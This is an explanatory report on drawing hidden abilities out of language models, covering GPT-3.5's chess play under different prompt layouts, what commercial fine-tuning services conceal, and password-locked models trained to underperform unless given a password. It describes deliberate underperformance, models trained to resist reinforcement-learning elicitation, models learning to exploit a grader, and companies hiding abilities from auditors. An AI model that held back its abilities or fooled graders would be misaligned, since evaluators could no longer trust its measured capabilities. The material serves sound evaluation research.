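The disclosure covers GPT-4 but neither of the GPT-3.5 models. Adam Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam, guessed from the strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that its data had contained a similar collection, which is plausible, but OpenAI did not confirm it. The match between the model's rating of 1,800 and the 1,800 cut-off means little, because the cut-off was a minimum and the average player in the data must have been stronger.

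Boris Power of OpenAI had put GPT-4's chess rating at about 1,800 without publishing any games. The GPT-4 that customers could use played far below that level in Slatton's tests, and Slatton came to believe that Power's figure was right for the model before its chat training. If so, OpenAI had an unreleased version of GPT-4 that played much better chess than the released version, which was built on the same pretrained weights.

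### A better prompt for the chat model

Players had found that chat models had some ability at chess before the completion model came out. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* compares two ways of playing against the GPT-3.5 chat model. The model could no longer find a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another when each message contained only the new move. When each message repeated the whole game so far, it played legally for 20 to 30 moves at a strength of around 1,000, and it checkmated Stockfish's lowest level in 22 moves.

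This evidence comes from six games, and the ratings for Stockfish's low levels are very approximate. But the model had the same weights in all six games, and repeating the earlier moves added no information to the conversation. It only made the message look more like the game records in the training data. Claude and Llama 2 models could not play legally with either prompt, perhaps because their developers had trained them on less chess data.

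A model that receives only a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are, which helps explain why the form of the list matters. Karvonen trained a small language model only on chess games, then tried to predict what was on each square from the model's intermediate values. The predictions were right for 99.2% of squares. If the errors were independent, about 40% of positions would still have at least one mistake among the 64 squares, and one misplaced piece is often enough to cause an illegal move.

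### Fine-tuning under two layouts

In the winter of 2023–24, researchers at MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, tested whether fine-tuning would remove this dependence on layout. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) reports the results.

The chess test examines a common assumption in evaluations, that a model gains nearly all its chess ability in pretraining and fine-tuning only has to connect that ability to the prompt. If so, making the connection should take little training, and further progress should then be much harder. Any sensible prompt should therefore lead to about the same performance once the model has been fine-tuned on it.

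The researchers tested the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo on positions from three sets of games: about 6,000 between people on the website Lichess, about 500 between versions of Stockfish 16 at different levels, and about 300 played by GPT-3.5 models. They cut each game at a random point and asked for the next move. Some prompts put the whole game so far into a single message. Others presented it as a conversation, with one side's moves in the user's messages and the other side's in the assistant's. The researchers also varied the instructions, and in one version of the conversation they wrote the moves in words, such as "pawn to e4".

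The researchers' main measure was the share of answers that were illegal moves. They also measured regret, which is how much worse the position is after the model's move than after Stockfish's, as evaluated by Stockfish 16. Regret varied a lot between positions, and the researchers could compare it only where every model in a group had played a legal move. That excluded many of the hardest positions, so regret probably understates the differences between models.

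Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves depended heavily on the prompt. The last column below gives the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row at each rate, assuming every move carries the same independent risk.

| Model and prompt | Illegal moves | Chance of 40 legal moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Completion model, playing White | about 0.1% | 96% |
| Completion model, playing Black | about 0.25% | 90% |
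| Chat model, best prompt | about 5% | 13% |
| Chat model, worst prompt | just over 25% | 1 in 100,000 |

The table leaves out prompts that often produced something other than a chess move. With around 6,800 positions, a rate of 0.1% for one colour is only a few illegal moves, so the gap between the completion model's two figures may be due to chance. The gap between the completion model and the chat model is far too large to be chance. With the best prompts, though, the chat model's regret was not clearly different from the completion model's, so its legal moves were about as good, at least in the easier positions this measure covers.

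Some prompt changes had odd effects. Telling the model to play at a rating of 2,000 hardly mattered, but repeating the task at the end of the message helped a great deal. Adding three examples meant to show correct notation made the model much worse. This may be partly because one of them, "aRxd3#", is written incorrectly (the column letter belongs after the R).

The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model separately on each prompt with a best-of-N method, which trains the model to imitate the best of several moves it proposes for a position. Afterwards, the models given the whole game in one message performed similarly, whatever their instructions, and often chose the same move. The models given the game split into a conversation still made more illegal moves and didn't converge on a common way of playing. Their moves matched those of the fine-tuned single-message models less often than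 the single-message prompts' moves had before tuning.

None of the fine-tuned models was as reliable as the completion model. The researchers concluded that either the chat format or OpenAI's chat training was holding all of them back. They also concluded that an evaluator who fine-tunes a model on one layout cannot assume that others would get no more from it with a different layout.

### Objections to the experiment

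Fabien Roger, who worked on the study of password-locked models, replied that the results did not support such a general claim. He wrote that GPT-3.5 had probably seen an enormous number of games in one notation, so chess might be unusually sensitive to layout. He proposed a narrower title, which the post now uses.

Roger also asked how many moves the model proposed for each position, how many examples it trained on, whether the researchers had tried other learning rates and more passes through the data, and whether they had run each condition more than once. The write-up leaves out these details. In his own experiments, a poor learning rate or too few passes had made fine-tuning much weaker. A second commenter agreed and thought the problem might have little to do with layout, because careless settings can ruin any fine-tuning run.

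These questions affect how to explain the two groups of models. The conversational layout might need ten times as much data, in which case a longer run could have recovered the ability. The best-of-N method could also have limited the model, since it trained the model only on moves the model had generated itself. Roger asked whether training on moves from a better source would have closed the gap. The method seems unlikely to fully explain the results on legality, because even under the worst prompt about three moves in four were legal, so four independent proposals would include a legal one more than 99% of the time. In practice, though, illegal moves probably cluster in positions where the model has lost track of the board, and every proposal may be illegal in those positions.

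Roger also suspected that OpenAI's service used a very small LoRA adapter, though OpenAI had not disclosed whether it did. If the concern is capacity, this objection is weaker than the others, because Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adapters can hold far more information than a typical customer's dataset contains. A badly chosen learning rate or an adapter on the wrong matrices would be a more likely problem.

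General carelessness hardly explains why the single-message prompts converged and the conversational ones did not, since both used the same service and method. If the settings were poor, they were poor for both, and the layout determined how much that mattered. With only one run per prompt, chance could account for one bad model, but hardly for a split that followed the layout so closely across all the prompts.

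### Three examples and a repeated game

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight brought the puzzle to a wider audience by playing 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that each model received the same query, and that the models generally played poorly, with only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct doing surprisingly well.

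Rauno's *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists the four explanations that Dynomight considered. Large base models may be able to play chess until instruction tuning destroys the ability. OpenAI may have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games. Some model architectures may suit chess better than others. Different kinds of training data may also compete, so that chess has to make up a large enough share of the total.

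The model that started the discussion, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had itself been instruction-tuned, which is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning destroys the ability. Dynomight also found a much smaller gap between base and chat models in other companies' families, where both played badly. Those base models may have had little chess ability to lose. The test was rough, however, partly because Dynomight gave base models an instruction-style prompt, which a reader pointed out is not the kind of text they are good at continuing. When an OpenAI model failed to produce a legal move in ten attempts, Dynomight chose one at random, so the scores mix playing strength with reliability. Even a space at the end of the prompt made the open models play much worse. Carlini had found a related problem when the model once added "-O" to an opponent's castling move, written "O-O", which turned it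 into castling on the other side.

A week later Dynomight had a partial answer. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises it as showing that turning a game into a chat conversation greatly lowers the quality of the moves, and that the right prompt can recover most of that quality. GPT-4o, a chat model, came close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when it was given three examples, each with a list of moves and a good reply, and made to write out the whole game so far before adding its own move.

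Three examples are too few to teach chess, and copying out a game adds no information about it, so GPT-4o must already have had nearly all of this ability. Both changes also fit the earlier results. When the model has just written out the game, its next move continues an unbroken list of moves, as it would in a PGN file. In the MATS experiment, the chat model never repeated the game first. Even the best layout put the game in the user's message and the move in the assistant's, so a break between turns always came just before the move.

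Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing. They are also easier to interpret, because fine-tuning on good games could have taught the model some chess.

### Which comparisons the evidence supports

Using gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to measure the chess skill latent in gpt-3.5-turbo assumes that both models came from the same pretraining run, or at least saw the same chess games. Their names and similar regret are evidence for this, but OpenAI never published how they were related, and it described the completion model only as having capabilities similar to "GPT-3 era models". A participant in the discussion that Slatton started suspected that OpenAI had given the completion model extra chess training, because someone had added a chess test to the company's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. If that is right, the chat model may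 never have had the skill that fine-tuning failed to bring out. The gap between illegal-move rates of 5% and 0.25% therefore does not measure hidden ability.

The comparison between layouts needs no such assumption, because both used gpt-3.5-turbo. Before any fine-tuning, about 95% of the model's moves were legal when it was given the whole game in one message. Yet it played worse after fine-tuning on the conversational layout than after fine-tuning on the single-message one. An evaluator who tried only the conversational layout would have underestimated the model and seen no sign of this in the results. This is the most solid finding in the episode, and it holds whether the cause was the layout, too little data or poor settings.

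Fine-tuning can also teach chess. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), Fauber trained language models with only 28 million and 125 million weights on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, and they learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems. Models that small are unlikely to have known much chess beforehand. A large enough dataset could therefore have given gpt-3.5-turbo skills it lacked, and without knowing how many examples the MATS researchers used, we can't rule out that some of the improvement was new learning. However, the single-message models played much the same across five prompts with different instructions, as one would expect if training had brought out one existing skill.

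A few additional runs would have made the case much clearer. The researchers gave the completion model only PGN prompts. Testing it on games written as plain-text conversations would have shown whether the layout alone accounts for the weaker play or whether OpenAI's chat training contributes. Fine-tuning a model of similar size that could not play chess, such as Llama 2, on the same examples would have shown how much those examples could teach. Repeating the conversational runs with more data, other learning rates and moves chosen by Stockfish would have tested Roger's objections directly. OpenAI has since retired these models, so it is too late to do these runs.

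### How later models play

Reasoning models play chess better than other chat models. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Only reasoning models scored above 50%. On average, reasoning models won 45% of their games, while the others won 0.7% and lost 72% through errors such as failing to give a valid move in the allowed number of attempts. The best, OpenAI's o3 with medium reasoning effort, won all 30. Against a chess engine, o3 with low effort reached a rating of about 758, only slightly above the average on the website whose ratings the researchers used as their scale.

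GPT-4o won one of its 30 games against the random player, drew 27 and lost two, whereas Dynomight had got it to play nearly as well as a model rated around 1,800. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the more obvious difference is the information the model was given. Kolasani and colleagues let it request a picture of the board and a list of legal moves, but gave it no record of the game. GPT-4o therefore had no sequence of moves to continue, which was what it was good at, and Dynomight had found that listing legal moves made play worse. Kolasani and colleagues also report that changes to the format had large effects on performance.

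By April 2026 the best language models had reached ratings similar to the 2023 completion model's, though on a different scale. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists two AI chess leaderboards, one for continuation and one for reasoning. Preview versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro led the continuation table at 1,810 and the reasoning table at 1,869, respectively. OpenAI is thus no longer the only company whose models play decent chess. The 59-point gap doesn't show how much better a model plays when it reasons than when it simply continues a game, because the leaders are different models.

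## What a commercial fine-tuning service fixes, filters and hides

In the chess experiment, nobody outside OpenAI knew how its service had changed the model's weights. Customers of a closed service choose the training data and a few settings, and the provider decides everything else. A low score after tuning may therefore result from a provider decision that the customer could not see or change. Some runs yield no score because the provider rejects the data or withholds the tuned model.

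### The starting model

A fine-tuning job normally starts from an assistant that has already been through post-training, so it tests the pretrained weights only indirectly. OpenAI used to offer fine-tuning on two models it had not trained to follow instructions, babbage-002 and davinci-002. It stopped accepting new training jobs for both in October 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of models and services it is retiring. In December 2025, Amazon launched Nova Forge, which lets customers start from earlier checkpoints of its Nova models, including ones from pretraining. On a service that offers only post-trained assistants, a customer whose tuned model fails at a task can't check whether the pretrained model would have done better.

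A before-and-after comparison also needs starting weights that stay the same. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, keeps the weights of generally available models fixed but warns that the weights of preview models might change. If a customer tests a preview model in March and fine-tunes it in May, part of the difference could come from an update to the starting weights.

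### An adapter of unknown size

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that the company uses LoRA. The guide covers OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and several open-weight models. It does not specify the rank or which matrices the adapter changes. It also describes LoRA loosely, as approximating the original matrix with one of lower rank. In LoRA, only the change added to the original matrix is low-rank.

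Microsoft's statement applies only to Microsoft's service. OpenAI runs its own, and doesn't specify in its customer guides whether it trains adapters or all the weights. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) noted the same omission. If OpenAI uses adapters, their size is unknown.

For a job with a few hundred examples, the adapter's unspecified rank matters little, because even a rank-1 adapter has more than enough capacity. Applying the adapter to the wrong weight matrices would do more harm.

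Google tells its customers more. For Gemini, Google Cloud offers adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 or 8, presumably the rank, and accepts up to 10 million text examples. The largest adapter may be too small for the largest datasets. On an 8-billion-weight model, a rank-8 adapter would have about 24 million trainable weights, while 10 million answers of 100 tokens each could contain up to a billion bits. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, so its adapters may be larger. Still, if fine-tuning on a very large dataset brings little improvement, the adapter's size could be the reason.

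### Settings, formats and instructions

Microsoft lets customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, and OpenAI's job records list the same three settings. Neither company's guide names the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch's loss into changes to the weights.

The multiplier sets the learning rate as a fraction of the pretraining rate. Microsoft suggests trying values from 0.02 to 0.2 but doesn't disclose the pretraining rate. Customers can test several multipliers to find which works best for their task, but they can't compare any of them with the learning rates in published LoRA experiments. They therefore can't tell from the multiplier alone whether a run trained too slowly.

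An automatic batch size can confuse a comparison between datasets of different sizes. If the customer leaves the batch size on automatic, Microsoft's service sets it to 0.2% of the number of training examples. A job with 500 examples then has a batch size of 1, and a job with 5,000 has a batch size of 10, so both make 500 updates per epoch. A customer who finds that ten times as much data hardly helped may be seeing the effect of larger batches. Setting the batch size by hand avoids the problem.

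OpenAI and Microsoft require training data formatted as chat conversations, so customers can't train the model simply to continue a document. This restriction may have limited the performance of the tuned models in the chess experiments.

The way a customer queries the tuned model can also lower its score. Microsoft warns that the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, must match the one used in training. Google Cloud reports that a tuned Gemini model may give worse answers when the customer requires a set structure, because the service doesn't apply that structure during tuning. A tester who rewrites the instructions, or whose test program requires structured output, could mistake a resulting drop in score for a missing ability.

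### Blocked data and blocked models

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the company's most advanced tunable models, describes two checks. Before training, the service screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if any exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds. They learn which categories caused a failure, but the service records only whether the model is deployable.

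OpenAI has similar checks for reinforcement fine-tuning. It screens training and test files, then assesses the finished model in 13 categories, including harassment, propaganda and advice on illegal acts.

Ordinary work can fail these checks. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft for help after the service rejected a classifier's training data for violent content. Ayala's organisation already had permission to change the filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover training. Ayala wrote that the flagged examples were essential and could not be removed. A classifier trained without them would have had no examples of the cases it most needed to recognise, so its mistakes on those cases would have been poor evidence about the underlying model.

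A block is also a bad measure of ability. The checks look for harmful content, and a model can write violent text without any dangerous expertise, or may have expertise that the simulated conversations don't cover. An outside evaluator whose tuned model is blocked therefore learns almost nothing about the skill they wanted to measure. Evaluators can report scores only for models that passed, which is a particular problem in research on dangerous abilities, where blocks are most likely.

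Deployed models have filters as well. By default, Microsoft checks prompts and answers with filters that customers can configure, and it returns an error naming the category when it blocks either. An evaluator can therefore count blocked answers separately from wrong ones. This was harder with Claude Fable 5, because an older model answered the flagged requests. But a test program that marks every error as a wrong answer will still underestimate the model.

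### Loss figures and hidden reasoning

For supervised jobs, Microsoft reports the training loss at each step, the validation loss after each epoch, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. A customer can use the two losses to roughly estimate excess description length (EDL).

OpenAI saves intermediate models from only the last three epochs of a supervised job, and Microsoft also keeps only the three most recent. After a ten-epoch job, the customer can no longer test the model as it was after its first pass through the data, which is when an existing ability would usually appear. The customer can run a separate one-epoch job to test the model at that stage.

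In reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on the validation examples. Selecting checkpoints this way makes them look somewhat better than they are, so the customer needs a separate set of questions for the final test.

Customers can see less of what training has changed in reasoning models than in other models. OpenAI's training records give the average reward and the average number of reasoning tokens, but customers don't see the reasoning itself. According to a participant in the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, they also can't train these models on reasoning they have written themselves. They can only reward or discourage the answers. So no customer could have repeated the experiment in which 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 improved a Qwen model on OpenAI's o4-mini instead.

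The token count is still a useful clue. OpenAI notes that it often changes drastically during training. If the token count and the score rise together, the model may simply be reasoning for longer, which a customer could check by running the untuned model at a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI also warns that a model can learn to exploit the grader and get high scores for wrong answers, which the customer has to detect from the answers alone.

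### Teaching new facts to five commercial models

Wu and colleagues tested how well such services can teach models facts. In 2024 they fine-tuned three OpenAI models and two Google models on four kinds of facts. Two kinds were new to the models: news from September 2024 and details about invented people, such as Falekefud Rabajevu's weight. The other two, changed medical guidelines and made-up names for functions in a programming library, replaced something the models already knew.

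The researchers used 150 questions about invented people and 50 questions of every other kind. They kept the services' default learning rates, set the batch size to 1, and made up to 30 passes through the new facts and up to 20 through the updated ones. They then tested the models on the training questions and on new questions that required the same facts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives each model's best score across the different numbers of passes.

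| Questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented people, as in training | 100% | 99% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Function names, as in training | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
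| Function names, in new code | 18% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Medical guidelines, as in training | 96% | 60% | 72% | 16% | 26% |
| Medical guidelines, in a patient's case | 54% | 36% | 30% | 16% | 22% |

The five models averaged 37% accuracy on reworded questions about new facts and 19% on the new questions about updated facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that updates are harder because the model has to replace existing knowledge and apply the change consistently.

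The OpenAI models often stored an answer without being able to use it. GPT-4o learned that an invented person called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, then answered "no" when asked whether Zihipel weighs more than 150. On such yes-or-no questions, the largest improvement in any model was from 38% to 45%, and with 150 questions that difference could easily be chance. The models also kept giving a memorised answer when the researchers moved the date in a news question into the future.

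Some of the drop on reworded news questions may have come from the system message, which the researchers changed along with the wording. Scores on the new questions kept rising after the models had memorised the training answers, so a customer who stopped as soon as training accuracy reached 100% would have stopped too early.

Google's results matter more for interpreting a failed run. Even at a generous 50 bits per answer, the 150 facts about invented people come to 7,500 bits, which any LoRA adapter on a model of this kind could hold. Yet after 30 passes the Gemini models could repeat at most 5% of them, and mostly still replied that they had no information about the person. Wu and colleagues suspect that the tuning was too weak to overcome the refusals Google had trained into the models. They report that small trials with other learning rates and batch sizes brought no improvement, though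 a broader search might have. Whatever the cause, the service accepted the data, completed the job and returned a model that had learned almost none of the facts. To a customer looking for a latent ability, the same result would have looked like evidence that the model lacked it.

After tuning, GPT-4o mini answered 98% of the reworded news questions correctly, although it could not have known the facts beforehand. A commercial service can therefore teach a model new facts that it can use. GPT-4o mini also did better than GPT-4o, the larger and generally more capable model, so scores after tuning don't reliably rank models by what their weights can support.

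Google has since replaced both Gemini models with newer versions, and OpenAI has shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these scores do not show how the current services perform.

### Smaller gains from a stronger model

In November 2023, OpenAI opened an experimental programme for fine-tuning GPT-4. It told customers, without giving figures, that early results showed meaningful improvements over the released model took more work than with GPT-3.5, which had gained substantially from fine-tuning.

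The Decoder's *Supersimple fine-tunes GPT-4 and sees diminishing returns in performance leaps* reports the same trend in an internal test of 100 questions by Supersimple, a data-analytics company with early access. Fine-tuning had greatly improved OpenAI's older Davinci model. GPT-3.5 gained less and GPT-4 gained the least, although the tuned GPT-4 performed best of the three.

A stronger assistant may gain less from fine-tuning because it already shows more of what it can do. If so, better models would have fewer latent abilities, at least on the tasks customers care about. But the customers' examples may also have been too simple to improve GPT-4, or the service's settings may have been poorly suited to it. OpenAI's remark and Supersimple's test are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

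A developer can also do more with its own model than self-service tuning allows. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* describes a programme, announced in the same month, in which the company's researchers would work with customers to train models for particular fields. A small gain from the public service therefore does not rule out a larger one by OpenAI's own staff using the same weights.

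### Which closed models customers can still tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never tuned a model, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. Tessl, a software company, links the decision to newer models that need less tuning.

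The choice of models has shrunk too. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI shut down the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Of the three models OpenAI listed for supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain. None remains for reinforcement fine-tuning, because o4-mini was the only one. In April 2026, shortly before the closure began, OpenAI's public guides listed no GPT-5 model for tuning.

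Microsoft, which keeps its own schedule, will let existing customers continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training ends when Microsoft retires the underlying model, which it has scheduled for 14 October 2026 for the GPT-4.1 family. The newest OpenAI model it lists for fine-tuning is GPT-5, which is available only for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft moved this option from preview to general availability in May, but customers still need approval (Microsoft, 2026).

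Google, by contrast, has been making more of its models available for fine-tuning. In spring 2026, a customer complained in the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that none of the Gemini 3 series could be tuned. By mid-June, Google's documentation listed two Gemini 3 series models as tunable, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The "Pro" in that title refers to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

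| Company | Closed models | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 (reinforcement fine-tuning only) | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 models | Google Cloud customers, as of June 2026 |

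Anthropic's models have been harder to fine-tune. In November 2024, Amazon made fine-tuning generally available on its Bedrock service for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model far weaker than the Opus and Mythos models.

Most of these models are old or small. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI now directs customers leaving older models to its GPT-5.6 series. Customers can use the remaining services to look for unreleased abilities in last year's assistants, but neither company lists the newest OpenAI models, where such an ability would matter most.

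### More control over open-weight models

Services that tune open-weight models remove many of these restrictions. Google Cloud offers both full fine-tuning and LoRA for models such as Llama 3.1, and says in *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* that full fine-tuning has the higher potential quality. Microsoft tunes Llama, Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's small Ministral-3B, but with LoRA.

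Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives customers much more control. They write the training loop themselves, choose the rank, learning rate and loss, and can download the finished adapter. Some of the models are pretrained but have had no post-training, so a customer can fine-tune a base model and its assistant version on the same examples and see which improves faster.

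A service that fine-tunes open models can't reveal what GPT-4.1 or Gemini contains, but it lets an evaluator test a job before running it on a closed model. If 300 demonstrations bring out a skill in several open models at rank 8 and at a wide range of learning rates, then a failure with the same demonstrations on Gemini is less likely to be due to hidden settings. If the skill appears at only one learning rate, a failure on Gemini is very weak evidence that Gemini lacks the skill, because the evaluator can't know what learning rate Google used.

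## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

When fine-tuning fails to bring an ability out of a commercial model, nobody outside the company can check whether the ability was there. Researchers avoid this by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then try to recover the ability without the password. They can test the model's full ability with the password, so they can count how often an elicitation method misses an ability that is present.

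Researchers often report the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers. This is the gain from elicitation divided by the gap between the model's scores with and without the password. If a model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 50%, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. An evaluator who didn't know about the password would see only the rise from 10% to 50%, and couldn't tell how much was still hidden.

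Fabien Roger proposed models with deliberately hidden abilities in *Password-locked models* (2023), partly to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying" and partly to find out how well a company could hide a model's abilities from auditors. Roger expected that prompting would fail against a good lock, that supervised fine-tuning on good answers would open it quickly, and that reinforcement learning would fail in some cases.

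### How a password lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues tested these predictions in 2024. For each problem, they collected a good answer from a strong model and a poor one from a much weaker model. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the locked model to give the good answer when the prompt contained the password and the poor answer otherwise.

The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem. Most of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would learn to respond only to the correct password rather than to any odd sentence.

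The researchers had also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that it would at least attempt each problem. The lock therefore hid correct answers, not just the format that a marking program expects.

| Task | Locked model | Model it imitates without the password | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion weights | Pythia, 1 billion | 3,837 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | 12,500 |
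| Explaining what is wrong with a program | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | 3,726 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion | 15,439 |

In a fifth task, tiny models with 18 million weights had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the models skipped half of the 32 functions. The researchers used this task to compare locks added by fine-tuning with locks present from the start of training.

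### How many demonstrations it took

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Like Donoway and colleagues' decisive example, one worked solution can show the model which behaviour the task calls for, though it can't teach competition mathematics.

Recovering the hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. An answer chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits of information, so each example gives the model little evidence about which behaviour to adopt, and it is easy to memorise. In both cases, the researchers got the best results by training for many passes on the same few examples. A customer who leaves the number of passes at a service's default could recover less of the ability from the same data.

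Demonstrations worked less well when the model could not imitate them closely. In the task of explaining faulty programs, the strong model had learned by reinforcement learning, and its explanations were much better than those the locked model learned to write from the reference explanations, even with many examples. Using the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations almost closed the gap. The locked model therefore still had the ability, and an evaluator with only the reference explanations would have underestimated it.

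Demonstrations that were often wrong also limited how much hidden ability fine-tuning recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous skills. If the new model was much better than the earlier one, the evaluation could have missed the difference.

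### Unlocking one subject by training on another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and tested them on others. In mathematics, training on one branch or difficulty level unlocked the rest just as well as training on a mixture. The effect also carried over between subjects in MMLU, though less evenly, and between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both.

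Giving each subject its own password did not stop training on one subject from unlocking the others. However, these locks were weaker even before that training. Compared with models that had a single password, these models performed better without the password and worse with it.

In another version, the language of the problem replaced the password. The model answered mathematics problems well in English but poorly in Spanish, where the problems also used a different notation for formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish answers was enough to unlock its mathematics in Spanish, although the data used to train the lock had contained no good Spanish answers. In the chess experiments, by contrast, the layout of the prompt still affected the model's play after fine-tuning.

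### Grades in place of demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good answers but a program can recognise them. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. A run therefore needed 32,000 graded answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning had needed a handful of demonstrations.

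Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty programs. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is so weak at competition problems that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning had no useful outputs to reward. Briefly fine-tuning the model on mediocre demonstrations first often led to high scores in fewer steps, because it gave the model a better starting point.

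Reinforcement learning failed even more clearly in Roger's 2023 post. Small Pythia models learned to add as many as ten one-digit numbers step by step, but without the password they left out every number after the sixth. Reinforcement learning barely raised accuracy without the password at any of four model sizes. Roger thought that longer training by someone with more experience might have solved this task, but expected reinforcement learning to fail altogether on similar tasks.

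Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that researchers can also train models to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit their hidden abilities, although supervised fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered them.

### Unlocking with wrong answers

Greenblatt's team also found that training on poor answers could sometimes restore a locked model's hidden ability. In one experiment they locked DeepSeek Math so that it imitated a weaker model, then trained it for 200 steps on just two of the weaker model's answers. Its score on other problems rose substantially. The improvement must have come from ability already in the weights, because the two answers were the same kind of poor work that the lock had trained it to produce.

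The effect did not appear in the programming task or in tiny models locked from the start of training. In the task of explaining faulty programs, it appeared only if the model had been through reinforcement learning on the task before the researchers locked it. On MMLU, it appeared when they built the lock from a model's full probabilities over the four options, but not when they used a single answer to each question.

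Random damage to the lock does not explain these results, because adding noise to the weights did not raise the scores. Part of the explanation may be that even a poor answer contains some tokens that are more likely under the strong behaviour than the weak one, so memorising them would push the model towards the strong behaviour. When the researchers trained only on tokens that were more likely under the weak behaviour, the effect fell by about half. One reader suggested that the model learns to treat the two memorised answers as exceptions and returns to its older behaviour for everything else. This could account for the other half, but no one has shown why a model would respond that way.

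Weak-answer unlocking makes it harder to judge an elicitation method by its success on locked models, because even two bad examples can partly unlock a model. Greenblatt and colleagues reply that the effect is small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, and that it is strongest after four times as many passes over the training data as they used in their main experiments. It can therefore explain only a small part of their results.

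### Sturdier locks

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, introduced a lock meant to be harder to open. They started with an ordinary password lock and added circuit breaking, a training method that changes a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt). Whenever the password is missing, the activations in a band of layers end up far from their original values.

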